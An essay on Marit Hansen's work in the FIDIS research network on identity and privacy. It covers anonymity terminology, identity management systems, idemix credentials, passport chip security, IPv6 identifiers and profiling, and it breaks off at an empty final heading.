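# Marit Hansen's work in the FIDIS network on the future of identity, 2004–2009

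## The FIDIS network, the Kiel data protection authority and Hansen's vocabulary of identity

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist who took part in the EU-funded research network FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society) from 2004 to 2009. Hansen ran the network's activity on "High-Tech IDs", co-edited three of its reports and, with the Dresden computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann, kept revising a set of definitions of anonymity and identity that other FIDIS researchers adopted. Hansen worked for the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD) in Kiel. English-language FIDIS papers call the authority ICPP.

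The network studied what happens to identity when people are recognised by a user account, an e-mail address or a mobile number instead of in person. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the network's 2009 book, Rannenberg, Royer and Deuker describe two opposing trends. Companies and states like to unify identities, with one login for every system in the firm or one bill for landline, mobile and internet. People who trade on eBay under a pseudonym keep their identities separate. Rannenberg and colleagues grant that a single login is convenient, but the more one identifier gives access to, the more an identity thief gains by stealing it. They write that merging all the data held by the tax office, the hospital and the health insurer would be unacceptable in many cultures. In her work, Hansen mostly favours keeping identities separate, with the proviso that the person concerned should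 have a say in what gets joined.

### Partners, activities and deliverables

FIDIS was a Network of Excellence, a type of grant in the EU's Sixth Framework Programme for research. These networks connected groups that already worked on the same subject. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of funded projects, FIDIS aimed to overcome the "extreme fragmentation" of research into the future of identity. It promised "public architecture & specifications" among its results, but its *Resources* page describes the contents of its repository as "studies, surveys, etc."

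FIDIS's *Inventory of topics and clusters* (2005) lists 24 partners. Most were universities, including Goethe University Frankfurt, Leuven, Tilburg, Karlstad, the London School of Economics and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Other partners included IBM's Swiss research laboratory, a Microsoft innovation centre in Germany and two forensic institutes, one of them part of the French gendarmerie. ULD was the only data protection authority on the list.

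The partners divided the work into seven activities: the concept of identity (titled "Identity of Identity"), profiling, interoperability of identity systems, forensics, "de-identification", high-tech IDs, and mobility. By September 2007 there were eight activities. *Future of Identity in the Information Society*, Hedbom's (2007) slides for a workshop on standards, shows privacy as a separate activity.

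A deliverable is a numbered report that an EU project must submit to its funder. The first digit is the work package number, so D2.1 is the first report of work package 2. The three deliverables that Hansen co-edited all belong to work package 3. Deliverables are collective texts. The title page names the editors, and a table inside may list who contributed to which chapter. An editor may not have written a given passage, and a contributor may have written only a few paragraphs of a chapter.

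### Why a data protection authority did research

According to Karlstad University's page *Marit Hansen*, Hansen headed the section for privacy-enhancing technologies and an "Innovation Centre Privacy & Security" at ULD. These technologies reduce the personal data a system collects or give people some control over the data they share. Hansen had worked on the technical and legal sides of such questions since taking a diploma in 1995.

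According to the Karlstad page, Hansen's team did this research and took part in technology design to support these tools and to give feedback on legislation. This makes sense for a supervisory body, which would otherwise usually see a system only once its design was finished and expensive to change, and might comment on draft laws without knowing what engineers can build. Before and alongside FIDIS, the team worked on AN.ON, an anonymity service for the internet (2001–2006), on SPIT-AL, a defence against spam calls over internet telephony (2005–2006), and on PRISE, which dealt with privacy in security research (2006–2008). ULD had also compared existing identity management systems in a 2003 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

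FIDIS partners analysed identity from the perspective of several disciplines, while partners in the parallel EU project PRIME (Privacy and Identity Management for Europe, 2004–2008) developed identity management systems, including for e-learning. Hansen worked in both projects. Her work in PRIME was largely outreach and tutorials.

### The definitions

The vocabulary is older than FIDIS and was never one of its deliverables. Pfitzmann wrote the first draft alone in July 2000. Hansen, then under the surname Köhntopp, joined him for the second draft a month later. The change history in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2009) lists 18 versions between June 2004 and December 2009. The June 2004 version added the part on identity. Earlier versions dealt with anonymity, unobservability and pseudonymity, mostly for people sending each other messages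 over a network.

The definitions below come from the July 2007 version of *Anonymity, Unlinkability, Undetectability, Unobservability, Pseudonymity, and Identity Management* (Pfitzmann and Hansen 2007). All of them take the standpoint of an "attacker", meaning anyone who works against the protection in question, such as a thief, an advertiser, an employer or possibly a state. The attacker uses all available information and normally forgets nothing.

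*Anonymity* means that the attacker "cannot sufficiently identify the subject within a set of subjects". That set, called the anonymity set, contains the people who might have performed the action, whom a footnote calls the "usual suspects". Anonymity is therefore always relative to a particular set of people and a particular observer.

*Unlinkability* of two or more items of interest (IOIs), which may be people, messages or actions, means that the attacker "cannot sufficiently distinguish whether these IOIs are related or not". Two messages from the same anonymity set are unlinkable if the probability that one person sent both is close enough to 1 divided by the number of senders. *Linkability* is the negation of unlinkability.

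*Unobservability* is stricter. It requires that outsiders cannot tell whether the item exists and that the people involved in it are anonymous even to each other. Filler traffic is one way to meet the first requirement. If a computer sends an even stream of encrypted data all day, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a real message.

A *pseudonym* is "an identifier of a subject other than one of the subject's real names", and *pseudonymity* is the use of pseudonyms as identifiers, whether or not they conceal who the subject is. A phone number in a public directory is a pseudonym, even though anyone can look up whose it is.

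An *identity* is any subset of a person's attributes that sufficiently identifies this person within any set of people. A person usually has several such subsets, so there is no such thing as "the" identity. A *partial identity* is a subset of attributes that represents the person in one context or role, and it may or may not single the person out. *Identity management* means administering these partial identities and choosing which one to use in each context, and under which pseudonym. Pfitzmann and Hansen call it privacy-enhancing if it sufficiently preserves unlinkability between the partial identities, and user-controlled if it makes the flow of attributes explicit and gives the user a large degree of control. They admit in a footnote that people do not always want maximum unlinkability, and hold that the user should decide how much linkage to allow within the law.

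Pfitzmann and Hansen repeat the word "sufficiently" because the properties come in degrees. They suggest measuring anonymity with Claude Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the attacker assigns to person i being the sender. Eight equally likely senders give 3 bits. But because entropy is an average, it can be high even when one person is badly exposed. Suppose the attacker gives one suspect a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 people. The entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely senders, but a guess at the main suspect is right half the time. Adding more unlikely people raises the entropy further without making that suspect any safer. Pfitzmann and Hansen therefore want measures for individuals as well as for the system as a whole.

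### One e-mail address in two files

Petra, an invented person, has three partial identities. As an employee of a shipping firm, she has a job title, a salary and a company e-mail address. As a patient of a skin clinic, she has a diagnosis, an insurer and an appointment on the first Monday of the month. As a customer of an online shop, she has a list of purchases, a parcel locker and a payment card. The clinic and the shop both file people by number, and both hold her private e-mail address, which consists of a nickname and two digits.

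Now an observer gets hold of the clinic's appointment list and the shop's customer file, and happens to know that this patient is among the shop's 2,000 customers. Without the address column, each customer is as good a candidate as any other. The chance of picking the right one is 1 in 2,000, or about 11 bits of uncertainty. Comparing the two address columns brings the uncertainty down to almost nothing. (Almost, because a spouse might use the same mailbox.)

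The observer now knows that the person with this diagnosis bought these things, collects parcels at this locker and pays with this card, but still has no name. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that an attacker can link partial identities without identifying the person. Linking does make identification easier, though. Few people live near that locker, wear that clothing size and visit a skin clinic on the first Monday of the month, and perhaps only one does. Two partial identities that did not single Petra out separately can together amount to an identity under the definition.

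The firm knows only the company address, so it still cannot reach the employee until Petra calls in sick from the private address.

The 2007 text sorts pseudonyms by how widely they are used. A *person pseudonym*, such as a nickname used in many contexts, gives the weakest protection. A *role pseudonym* is used in one role, such as that of customer. A *relationship pseudonym* is used with one partner, so Petra could have prevented the comparison by giving the clinic one address and the shop another. A *role-relationship pseudonym* is limited to one role with one partner. A *transaction pseudonym*, new for each order, gives the strongest protection. None of these helps if something else makes the link, such as the locker appearing in both files or the same odd grammatical mistake in two messages. Since the attacker does not forget, a new address next month would not remove the old link.

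Hedbom drew much the same picture for the standards workshop, grouping a person's attributes under work, health care, shopping, leisure and public authority. The next slide includes the remark that the borders "are blurring".

### What the revisions changed

Some of the 18 versions only added translations, which covered eight languages by the end of 2009. Others changed the meanings of terms, which is easiest to see by comparing them with the July 2004 version, *Anonymity, Unobservability, Pseudonymity, and Identity Management* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2004).

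In 2004, two items counted as unlinkable if they were "no more and no less related" than they were according to the attacker's prior knowledge. Records of the patient and the shopper would therefore have been "unlinkable" even to an observer who already knew they were the same person, provided the files told him nothing new. A 2004 footnote accepted this as a "degenerated" case. The 2007 version removed it by defining each property both as a state and as a "delta", the difference that the attacker's observations make. For the observer who already knew everything, the delta is zero, but the records are still not unlinkable. This seems to me the most useful correction of the period, because a company that had already merged its files could otherwise have claimed that a new system harmed nobody's unlinkability.

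The May 2006 version introduced *undetectability*, which means that the attacker cannot sufficiently distinguish whether an item exists. This is roughly what "unobservability" had meant before, but that definition could not hold for the recipient of a message, who can hardly fail to notice it. Pfitzmann and Hansen therefore redefined unobservability as the two-part property described above. The same version narrowed "pseudonym", which in 2004 had covered every identifier, even the name on an identity card.

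In 2007 Sandra Steinbrecher, who had commented on earlier drafts, found a counterexample to the text's claim that if senders are anonymous, the relationship between sender and recipient is also hidden. If many anonymous senders all write to the same recipient, each of them knows where the message went. Pfitzmann and Hansen replied that they had never meant anonymity against oneself, and restricted the claim to outsiders. The December 2009 version added an account of identity as the negation of anonymity and of unlinkability.

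### What FIDIS took over

D2.1, the 2005 inventory, was the network's own attempt at a common language. Its editors were Thierry Nabeth of the business school INSEAD and Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who also led the profiling reports. The table of contributors lists Hansen for chapter 3, on identity and identification, with the note "contributed to some content". The version history credits Hansen with "some content that was integrated in the key concepts". The report gives Hansen no further credit and does not identify which passages are Hansen's.

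FIDIS lists the 2004 version of the terminology among the documents that supplied most of the chapter's content, and says its concepts can be imported directly. The chapter also reprints two figures with Hansen's permission. One, from a 2001 article by Sebastian Clauß and Hansen, shows the partial identities of a woman called Alice. The other comes from ULD's 2003 study.

Other parts of chapter 3 came from the Swiss partner VIP, which added virtual identity, and from Hildebrandt, who clarified the distinction between identity and identification. D2.1's definitions also differ slightly from Pfitzmann and Hansen's. D2.1 treats identity as a set of characteristics that represents a person, and identification as the process of linking a person to that set. Petra's shopping record is therefore an identity under D2.1, but for Pfitzmann and Hansen it is only a partial identity unless it singles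 Petra out. D2.1 also sets aside a sense of identity, who a person really is, that no information technology can reach. Pfitzmann and Hansen's terminology has a counterpart in the "I" that only the individual self can access, but its working definitions are based on attributes.

Alongside the printed report, D2.1 included a wiki in which all partners were to define terms together. The editors conceded that contributions had been unequal and too few, and that senior people tended to write least. Pfitzmann and Hansen, by contrast, kept revising their document, taking in other people's comments and naming the commenters. Their document in turn borrowed from FIDIS. Several commenters were FIDIS researchers, including Claudia Diaz of Leuven and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle of VIP, and the "identifiability set" in the 2007 text goes back to a talk that Hildebrandt gave at a FIDIS workshop in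 December 2003.

Later deliverables relied openly on the document. D13.6, FIDIS's *Privacy Modeling and Identity*, has a section on the "Pfitzmann-Hansen Terminology". The *Terminology* page of the addendum to D13.1 calls it "the best available terminology" and recommends it as the source for many of the deliverable's terms. This praise is not fully independent, since the same page states that most of the deliverable's contributors had also contributed to the terminology. The page is more cautious about other disciplines, calling a dictionary acceptable to technologists, lawyers and social scientists "the Grail" and Pfitzmann and Hansen's text a starting point from the technical side.

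## Identity management, identity documents and network protocols, 2005–2008

Pfitzmann and Hansen had defined what user-controlled identity management should do, but whether people could get software that did it was a separate question. FIDIS's first report on high-tech IDs, *D3.1* (2005), surveys 60 systems. Hansen edited it with Matthias Bauer and her ULD colleague Martin Meints.

### Three types of system

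FIDIS sorts the systems by who manages the data and what kind of data it is.

In type 1, account management, an organisation creates accounts, checks who is logging in and decides what each account may open. Petra's shipping firm would have such a system for its staff, perhaps a directory service like Microsoft's Active Directory. In type 2, profiling, an organisation gathers log files or customer records to personalise a service or analyse behaviour, as Petra's online shop might do with her purchases. In type 3, users manage their own roles and pseudonyms. A program on Petra's computer would record that she gives one e-mail address to the clinic and another to the shop.

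In Meints and Gasson's *High-Tech ID and Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the 2009 FIDIS book, Meints linked each type of identity management to a kind of identity: assigned by an organisation, derived from data, or chosen by the person. The types also mix. For example, a user who wants a shop to trust a pseudonym may need a third party to vouch for it, and that third party will run its own account system. By 2005, vendors of account management were already moving into customer relations, where the same records can be used to build profiles.

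### What came from the 2003 study

Much of the groundwork for D3.1 had been done two years earlier. In September 2003 ULD and the notarial firm Studio Notarile Genghini completed *Identity Management Systems (IMS): Identification and Comparison* for the Joint Research Centre's institute in Seville. Hansen's publication list credits the study to Hansen, Henry Krasemann, Christian Krause, Martin Rost and Riccardo Genghini. The commission probably grew out of the Centre's work on "virtual residence", the online counterpart of a home, since CORDIS lists a report on identity management systems, due in summer 2003, among the planned results of that work.

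FIDIS acknowledges borrowing from the study. Its tables of products start from the study's list, with a number of products deleted and several added. The structure of a planned FIDIS database and some of the privacy mechanisms also come from the study. The classification by product, described below, is new.

The origin of the three types is less clear. D3.1 cites the 2003 study at the end of its list of types, but in 2009 Meints reported knowing of no typology before 2004. The citation directly follows type 3, so it may cover only the description of user-controlled systems, which would be consistent with Meints's account.

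Hansen therefore had two roles in D3.1, as one of its three editors and as one of the five authors of its main source.

### The survey

The survey divides products into three classes according to how central identity management is to them. It is the main purpose of class 1 products. Class 2 products, such as eBay, which lists the reputations of buyers and sellers, do something else but depend on it. Class 3 products only include some of it, as a web browser does when it stores passwords and fills in forms.

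FIDIS divides these classes into 14 subclasses, with very uneven numbers of entries. Single sign-on, where one login opens many services, has eleven. The management of partial identities, which Hansen's definitions were about, has four, including iManager, a prototype for handheld computers. The subclass for intermediaries in physical delivery, which might have kept Petra's address from the shop, has no entries.

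The classes were also hard to apply consistently. D3.1 puts the social networks Orkut and Friendster in class 1. In 2009 Meints used social networks as an example of growth in class 3, because most earned their money from market research and advertising. Meints's placement seems better for judging what such a company will do with the data, but it depends on the business model, which a user cannot see from the software.

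FIDIS then lists ten mechanisms for a user-controlled system. The first three are its functions: administering identities, giving notice of what happens to data, and giving the user control. The next three are security, privacy and interoperability. The last four are trustworthiness, law enforcement and liability, usability, and affordability, most of which are meant to make the tools attractive to a wider public. For account management, FIDIS lists only six mechanisms. Three are the functions of account administration, logging and access control, and the other three also appear in the list for user-controlled systems.

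Protecting privacy can mean quite different things in practice. An employer does it by storing only necessary data and giving staff access according to their role. A user-controlled tool is supposed to prevent data from being linked, by using pseudonyms and making anonymity the default. It should also keep a history of what each communication partner has learned about the user. For e-mail, according to FIDIS, this means storing all messages in full, because software cannot pick out the passages that matter for privacy. The user would then have an archive that is itself worth stealing.

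FIDIS lists data retention under law enforcement and comments that it is "contrary to privacy". FIDIS gives a similar list for profiling systems but leaves the analysis to another work package.

### How an idemix credential proves one attribute

The most ambitious user-controlled system in D3.1 is idemix, which IBM's research laboratory in Zurich developed. It addresses two weaknesses of ordinary digital certificates. A certification authority can issue a certificate for a pseudonym, but, as Meints and Gasson explain in their chapter, the authority knows the holder's real name and can reveal it. The holder also shows the same certificate every time, so two shops can compare copies and find that they have the same customer.

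Suppose Petra wants to buy whisky online and must prove that she is over 18. Following the description by FIDIS, with a town hall as the issuer, the steps are:

1. Petra has a master secret, a number known only to her. All her pseudonyms and credentials depend on it.
2. She registers with the town hall under a pseudonym.
3. The town hall uses its private key to sign a statement containing the pseudonym and some attributes, such as her age and an expiry date. The signed statement is the credential.
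4. At the shop, Petra chooses to prove only "age over 18". Her software keeps the credential and instead proves two things: that she has the town hall's signature on a statement with such an age in it, and that she knows the master secret behind the pseudonym in that statement.
5. The shop checks the proof with the town hall's public key. It learns neither her age nor the pseudonym.

Step 4 relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The Schnorr protocol is a textbook example. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. Petra's secret is s = 7, and everyone knows y = 2⁷ = 13. She picks a random number r = 4 and sends t = 2⁴ = 16. The shop replies with a random challenge, c = 3. Petra answers with z = r + cs = 25, which she reduces to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps here. The shop checks that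 2ᶻ equals t·yᶜ, and both equal 8.

A cheat who does not know s can prepare for only one value of c, and so has a one in eleven chance of succeeding. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the chance is practically zero. The answer does not reveal s, because the random r masks it and Petra uses each r only once. Idemix applies the same principle to signatures and hidden attributes. According to D3.1, showing a credential takes about as much computing as producing a few ordinary RSA signatures, so speed was not a major obstacle even in 2005.

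Each proof is freshly randomised, so the shop cannot link two visits by Petra, even if the shop and the town hall pool their records or are the same organisation. For a voucher that should work only once, the issuer can use a "one-show" credential. If someone shows it twice, the issuer can calculate the pseudonym from the two records.

The designers also had to stop people from sharing credentials. Two friends, each with one of two required credentials, might pose as one customer, so idemix lets the shop demand proof that both credentials depend on the same master secret. To discourage lending, the designers proposed that anyone who gave away one credential would have to give away all of them. That feature was left for a later version of the prototype.

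Anonymity can also be conditional. Petra encrypts her pseudonym for a third party and states when that party may decrypt it, and the shop can verify that the encryption is genuine. In a dispute, the third party decides whether the condition has been met. In a separate assessment of idemix, FIDIS points out that the customer has to trust this party, and that idemix cannot control how others use personal data once they have it.

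Petra's orders would still be linkable through her usual parcel locker, regardless of what the cryptography hides. FIDIS also states that idemix needs an anonymous communication channel, because the network connection may otherwise reveal the user's identity.

### An experimental market

Idemix and many of the other user-controlled systems were prototypes. FIDIS applied a standard model of product life cycles, which runs from an experimental phase through expansion and maturity to decline. It placed account management and profiling in the expansion phase. It classed user-controlled tools as still experimental because solutions varied greatly, there was little commercial activity and a large share of the work was publicly funded.

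Account management systems had a much larger commercial market than user-controlled tools, which came mostly from universities, public projects and open-source programmers. Market researchers cited in D3.1 put sales of account management systems at $748 million in 2004 and forecast $3 billion for 2007 and $10.2 billion for 2008. FIDIS saw no need for public money to promote the technology of those systems.

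Many of the tools were also hard to use. FIDIS praises iManager but cites first-generation anonymous remailers, which strip the sender's address from e-mail, as an example of poor usability. One cause was a lack of integration, which FIDIS found even within a single service such as e-mail. A person who wanted encryption, a pseudonym and a hidden address had to combine separate programs.

Hansen still argued for user-controlled identity management tools. In 2006 she contributed two pages, titled "User-Controlled Identity Management – The Future of Privacy", to D2.6, the network's booklet of use cases and scenarios. In a journal article two years later, she asked whether user-controlled identity management was "the key to the future of privacy".

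The reasoning goes back at least to 2003. In *Identity Management Systems*, published that year, Hansen and Berlich start from how people intuitively handle roles in daily life and say that they may legitimately want to do the same online. In *PRIME*, Hansen, Borcea-Pfitzmann and Pfitzmann say that project aims to let people take control of their own privacy.

This argument concerns what people are entitled to, and D3.1 does not refute it. But a claim about the future of privacy is also a forecast, and the survey's findings were discouraging for that forecast. PRIME could improve the tools, but it was publicly funded, and FIDIS counted such projects as a sign of an experimental market. A later study for the Joint Research Centre still found that usability and minimum disclosure were marginal in the market for electronic identity. The EU's identity wallets have since reopened the question.

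### Passports with a radio chip

D3.1 ended with a warning about radio chips (RFID). In most identity systems the user logs in deliberately, but someone with a reader can query a radio chip without the holder noticing. European governments were about to put such chips into passports under an EU regulation of December 2004, which required the chips to hold a facial image and, later, fingerprints.

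Meints and Hansen edited FIDIS's *Study on ID Documents* (*D3.6*, 2006). Its sources range from Austria's citizen card to the British identity card bill. Hansen later co-wrote a paper on chip-enabled passports with Eleni Kosta, Meints and Mark Gasson (2007) and one on the German ePass with Meints (2008).

The basic protection of these passports is Basic Access Control. A border officer's scanner reads the printed lines at the foot of the data page and computes a key from the passport number, date of birth and expiry date. The chip releases its data only to a reader with that key, so in principle only someone who has seen the open passport can read the chip.

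The weakness is that these three items are easy to narrow down. A nine-digit number, a birth date within a century and an expiry date within ten years allow about 10⁹ × 36,500 × 3,650 combinations, or 57 bits. But suppose an eavesdropper has recorded a passport check and knows Petra's date of birth, and her country numbers its passports in order and issues 10,000 a day. Each expiry date then leaves only 10,000 possible numbers, which makes 36.5 million keys, or about 25 bits. An ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. The key also never changes while the passport is valid, so a hotel that once copied the data page could read the chip years later if it got a reader close enough.

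A leak is worse if it includes biometric data, because Petra can replace her passport but not her fingerprints. Biometric data may also contain more information than a border check needs. The references in D3.6 include a 1994 paper on fingerprint asymmetry and sexual orientation in men, and a 2002 paper with evidence against such a relationship. An inference from fingerprints to sexual orientation can harm someone if an official believes it, even if the inference is worthless.

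Where the data are kept also matters. A traveller's fingerprint can be checked against the chip in the traveller's own passport without a central collection, but identifying an unknown person requires one, and that collection can then be used for other purposes. D3.6 cites a newspaper article by the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs whose title states that biometric data do not belong in a database.

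In the Budapest Declaration on machine-readable travel documents of September 2006, FIDIS researchers said that European governments had in effect forced citizens to adopt passports that reduced their security and privacy. They called on governments to inform citizens of the risks and, in the longer term, to develop a new security concept. The declaration should be credited to the network rather than to Hansen personally. Germany had been issuing chip passports since November 2005, so the researchers were asking for changes to a system already in use. European passports did get a stronger mechanism for fingerprints, which requires the reading device to prove first that it is authorised, but the facial image was still protected only by the weaker key.

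### Identifiers in network traffic

*A Study on Network Protocols and Privacy-Aware Communication* (D3.8, May 2008), which Hansen edited with Ammar Alkassar, examines how ordinary network traffic can reveal who someone is before anyone has asked for a name, much as a passport chip can. The subject follows directly from idemix's need for an anonymous channel. D3.1 had already called anonymity on the lower layers of the network essential for identity management. Hansen is the only named author of the six pages on protocols in the 2009 FIDIS book.

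An address in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, has two halves. The first identifies the network and the second identifies the device on it. Under the original method of automatic configuration, a computer built the second half from the serial number of its network card by inserting the characters ff:fe in the middle and flipping one bit near the start. A card numbered 00:1b:63:84:45:e6 thus always produced the ending 021b:63ff:fe84:45e6.

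If Petra takes her laptop from home to the clinic's waiting room, only the first half of its address changes. A website that she visits from both places can recognize the machine by the second half, even if she has deleted her cookies and logged in under a different pseudonym. It can also detect that the machine has moved to the clinic's network. In Pfitzmann and Hansen's terms, the address works as a person pseudonym, the weakest kind, and Petra never chose it. An idemix proof sent from that laptop would still hide her age, but the shop could use the address to link her visits.

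Engineers had published a remedy in 2001, in which the computer generates a random second half of its address and replaces it regularly. If the operating system has this function switched on, the second half can no longer be used to track the computer from place to place. The first half still reveals the user's network, which for a home connection may point to a single household. Hiding it requires an anonymity service such as ULD's AN.ON, which passes traffic through intermediaries so that the website receives only the last one's address.

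Few users would find such a setting, so the people who design protocols and operating systems effectively make the decision. In 2013 Hansen and six co-authors published *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* through the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical development of the internet. In it, they ask designers to consider which identifiers a protocol exposes, who can observe them and how long they last.

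## Profiling and transparency tools, 2005–2009

Separate pseudonyms and random network addresses make it harder to link Petra's data. They protect her less from a bank or insurer that judges her by what other people have done. FIDIS studied such judgements in its work package on profiling, which Mireille Hildebrandt led from Brussels.

### Who wrote what

Hansen's part in the profiling reports was small, if she had one at all. Hildebrandt wrote the definitions in D7.2, the 2005 inventory of profiling practices, after a workshop with all partners. The report's ULD sections are credited to Martin Meints. In D7.4, Hildebrandt, Gutwirth and De Hert wrote about the implications of profiling for democracy and the rule of law, and Meints was one of four people who replied. Hildebrandt edited D7.7, on radio chips and profiling, with Meints, and D7.9, on building legal rules into technology, with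 Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg.

*Profiling the European Citizen* (Hildebrandt and Gutwirth, 2008), the academic book that came out of the work package, includes chapters by more of Hansen's colleagues. Meike Kamp, Barbara Körffer and Meints wrote one on loyalty programmes and scoring, and Nils Leopold and Meints wrote one on fraud at work.

Hansen's 2015 publication list includes her three deliverables on high-tech IDs and even her two pages in D2.6, but no profiling deliverable. The list is incomplete, however. It omits D2.1, to which she contributed some content, so she may also have supplied a passage to one of the profiling reports. Her main contribution to the subject in these years was a separate paper on transparency tools.

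### Six steps and two kinds of profile

D7.2 defines a profile as a set of correlated data that identifies and represents someone or something. A personalised profile represents one person and uses that person's data, such as a bookshop's record of what a customer reads. A group profile describes a category, such as people with an increased risk of breast cancer. Its members need not know each other or know that they belong to it.

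FIDIS's *D7.2* takes its account of how organisations make group profiles from Ana Canhoto and James Backhouse of the London School of Economics, who studied how banks look for money laundering. It has six steps:

1. *Collection.* The organisation records facts as data. Anything it does not record cannot count later, and an error at this point can distort the profile.
2. *Preparation.* It links the records that concern the same person, even if it does not know who that is.
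3. *Data mining.* An algorithm searches the records for patterns, such as "A occurs in 93% of the cases that B occurs".
4. *Interpretation.* Analysts decide whether a pattern means anything in its context.
5. *Decision.* The organisation decides what to do with people who fit the pattern.
6. *Application.* The profile goes into use among people whose norms affect how they read it. What counts as a suspicious payment in one country may be ordinary in another.

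Pseudonyms interfere with the preparation step, because the organisation can link only the records under each one.

Data miners often start without a hypothesis and want a prediction, whatever the cause, whereas social scientists traditionally start with a hypothesis and look for causes. Experts writing for the Council of Europe, who cite D7.2, point out that people often use "profiling" to mean only the last step, when an organisation infers something about a particular person. Most of the work is done before that step, and much of it may have involved only other people's data.

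### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has records of 2,000 past borrowers who lived in a certain postcode and had moved house twice in three years. Of these, 240 (12%) defaulted. The bank earns €600 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €6,000 on a default, so it breaks even when one borrower in eleven (about 9.1%) defaults. It refuses anyone in a category with a higher default rate.

The bank refuses Petra, who has just moved to this postcode, her second move in three years. She has paid every bill on time for ten years, but she paid landlords and electricity companies, and the bank does not have their records.

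Refusing these loans makes sense for the bank. On 100 loans to people in the category, it would earn €52,800 from the 88 who repay and lose €72,000 on the 12 who do not. But 88 of the 100 people it turns away would have repaid. Suppose also that 500 of the 2,000 past borrowers had payment histories as good as Petra's, and that only ten of them defaulted. At that 2% default rate, the bank would make an average of €468 on each loan. It has refused a profitable customer because it knows only her category.

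Anton Vedder of Tilburg, who wrote the relevant part of D7.2, calls this kind of group profile *non-distributive*. A distributive profile is true of every member of the group. For example, everyone in Petra's category has moved twice. The default rate is an average, so an individual can be a clear exception. Vedder gives the example of an insurer that refuses someone life insurance because of the average health risks in their postcode. He argues that traditional privacy rules do not apply to such profiles, because nobody can trace the information back to an individual. He sees the problem as one of fairness and discrimination.

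### Loyalty cards, credit scores and cashiers

ULD had met group profiles in its supervisory work. For FIDIS, Meints reported on three uses of profiling in Germany.

In December 2003 ULD examined 16 customer loyalty programmes for the federation of German consumer organisations. Besides what they needed to calculate discounts, many programmes collected dates of birth, telephone numbers, family status, income and details of what people bought, when and where. They used these data mainly for market research and advertising. ULD found numerous minor and major breaches of the German data protection act. All 16 programmes cited trade secrecy and did not adequately explain where and for how long they stored the data, or how and why they processed them. Customers had signed a declaration of consent, but ULD considered it legally ineffective because they could not know what they were agreeing to.

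Credit scoring had a different problem with consent. German banks had founded a credit bureau, SCHUFA, and passed it information about customers' accounts and financial behaviour. The law required the customer's consent, but according to Meints no respectable bank accepted customers who withheld it. SCHUFA compared people with reference groups and gave each person a score between 0 and 1,000. It did not publish the full method, and customers could not find out their own scores. Critics claimed that the scoring violated section 6a of the data protection act, which restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. This argument later reached the courts.

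Meints warned that SCHUFA might assign someone to the wrong group, and that this person might then be unable to open any bank account. He gave no figure for how often this happened. Petra's case is harder to correct because the bank has placed her in the right category and is still wrong about her.

Supermarkets used profiling to find cashiers who stole from the till, for instance by entering refunds for bottles that nobody had returned. Employers investigated cashiers who had entered more refunds than average. A Swiss chain claimed to have caught 50 cashiers and saved €200,000. Meints had no German figures. The Swiss figures are hard to judge without knowing how many honest cashiers came under suspicion, perhaps because they worked at the till nearest the bottle return.

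Here the profile at least led only to an investigation, in which a cashier could explain the refunds. Petra got a refusal.

### What people should be able to see

Hansen came to profiling from identity management, where D3.1 had classed profiling systems as one of three types of identity management system. In August 2007 she spoke at a FIDIS summer school in Karlstad about what people should be able to see of the systems that profile them. Her paper, "Marrying Transparency Tools with User-Controlled Identity Management", appeared the next year in IFIP's *The Future of Identity in the Information Society*.

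Hansen argues that privacy depends on a fair balance of power, and that people can discuss that balance only if they can see it. She adapts a distinction from the American writer David Brin between tools "that help ME see what OTHERS are up to" and tools that do the reverse. Individuals will generally want more of the first kind and fewer of the second. Hansen thought the handling of personal data lagged behind food and medicines, which already came with information for the consumer.

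Before exchanging data, people should be able to find out whom they are dealing with. A company's own assurances are rarely enough, so Hansen looks to third parties. They might award privacy seals (one of her examples is ULD's own), publish blacklists, as the Swedish consumer agency did, or collect customer ratings, as eBay did. Ratings are the least reliable, because the company may have made up the customers or bribed them.

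During the exchange, people need to understand the privacy policy. The web standard P3P let a site publish its policy in a form that software can read, so Petra's browser could show her a Swedish shop's policy in German. Data protection authorities could supply browser settings that matched national law, and if a shop did not work with those settings, its customers would have grounds for a complaint. Hansen concedes that the P3P vocabulary was a simplified compromise, since countries do not agree on what privacy means. She also discusses icons as a substitute for long texts.

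*Afterwards*, people should be able to check what happened to their data and have errors corrected. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave them rights of access, correction and deletion, but most services offered no way to use these rights online. Belgium and Norway already let citizens look up their entry in the national register and see who else had looked at it, apart from the police and security agencies.

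### The Data Track

The Data Track, a function in PRIME's prototype, could bring these tools together. It recorded on the user's own computer what the user had disclosed, to whom, when and under which privacy policy.

Suppose Petra orders a coat. The Data Track records the date, the shop, the pseudonym she used, her parcel locker and the shop's promise not to pass on her data. Three months later, a company she has never dealt with sends an advertisement to an e-mail address she gave only to this shop. She can then look up the order in the Data Track and find the shop's promise.

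Hansen describes how software could then help Petra ask the shop what it has done with her data. The software would find the right contact address and help her specify which data she means. It would also help her prove that she is the person behind the pseudonym without revealing anything new, such as a second e-mail address. If the shop did not answer, the software would send a reminder and, if necessary, prepare a complaint to the supervisory authority.

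PRIME also designed a news feed for security problems. Each item was digitally signed and included the affected product, a description of the weakness and a recommended remedy. Users could set how far they trusted each news provider. If a user's software had a flaw, the system could warn them before they next disclosed information, or suggest that they stop using a particular partial identity. Hansen wanted a similar feed for privacy risks, such as when one company buys another and can combine their databases, but she knew of no structured source for such news.

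The prototype recorded only structured information, such as completed forms and pseudonyms. If Petra mentioned her skin condition in a message to the shop, the Data Track would not record it. A complete e-mail archive, as in D3.1, would capture such messages.

### The limits Hansen admits

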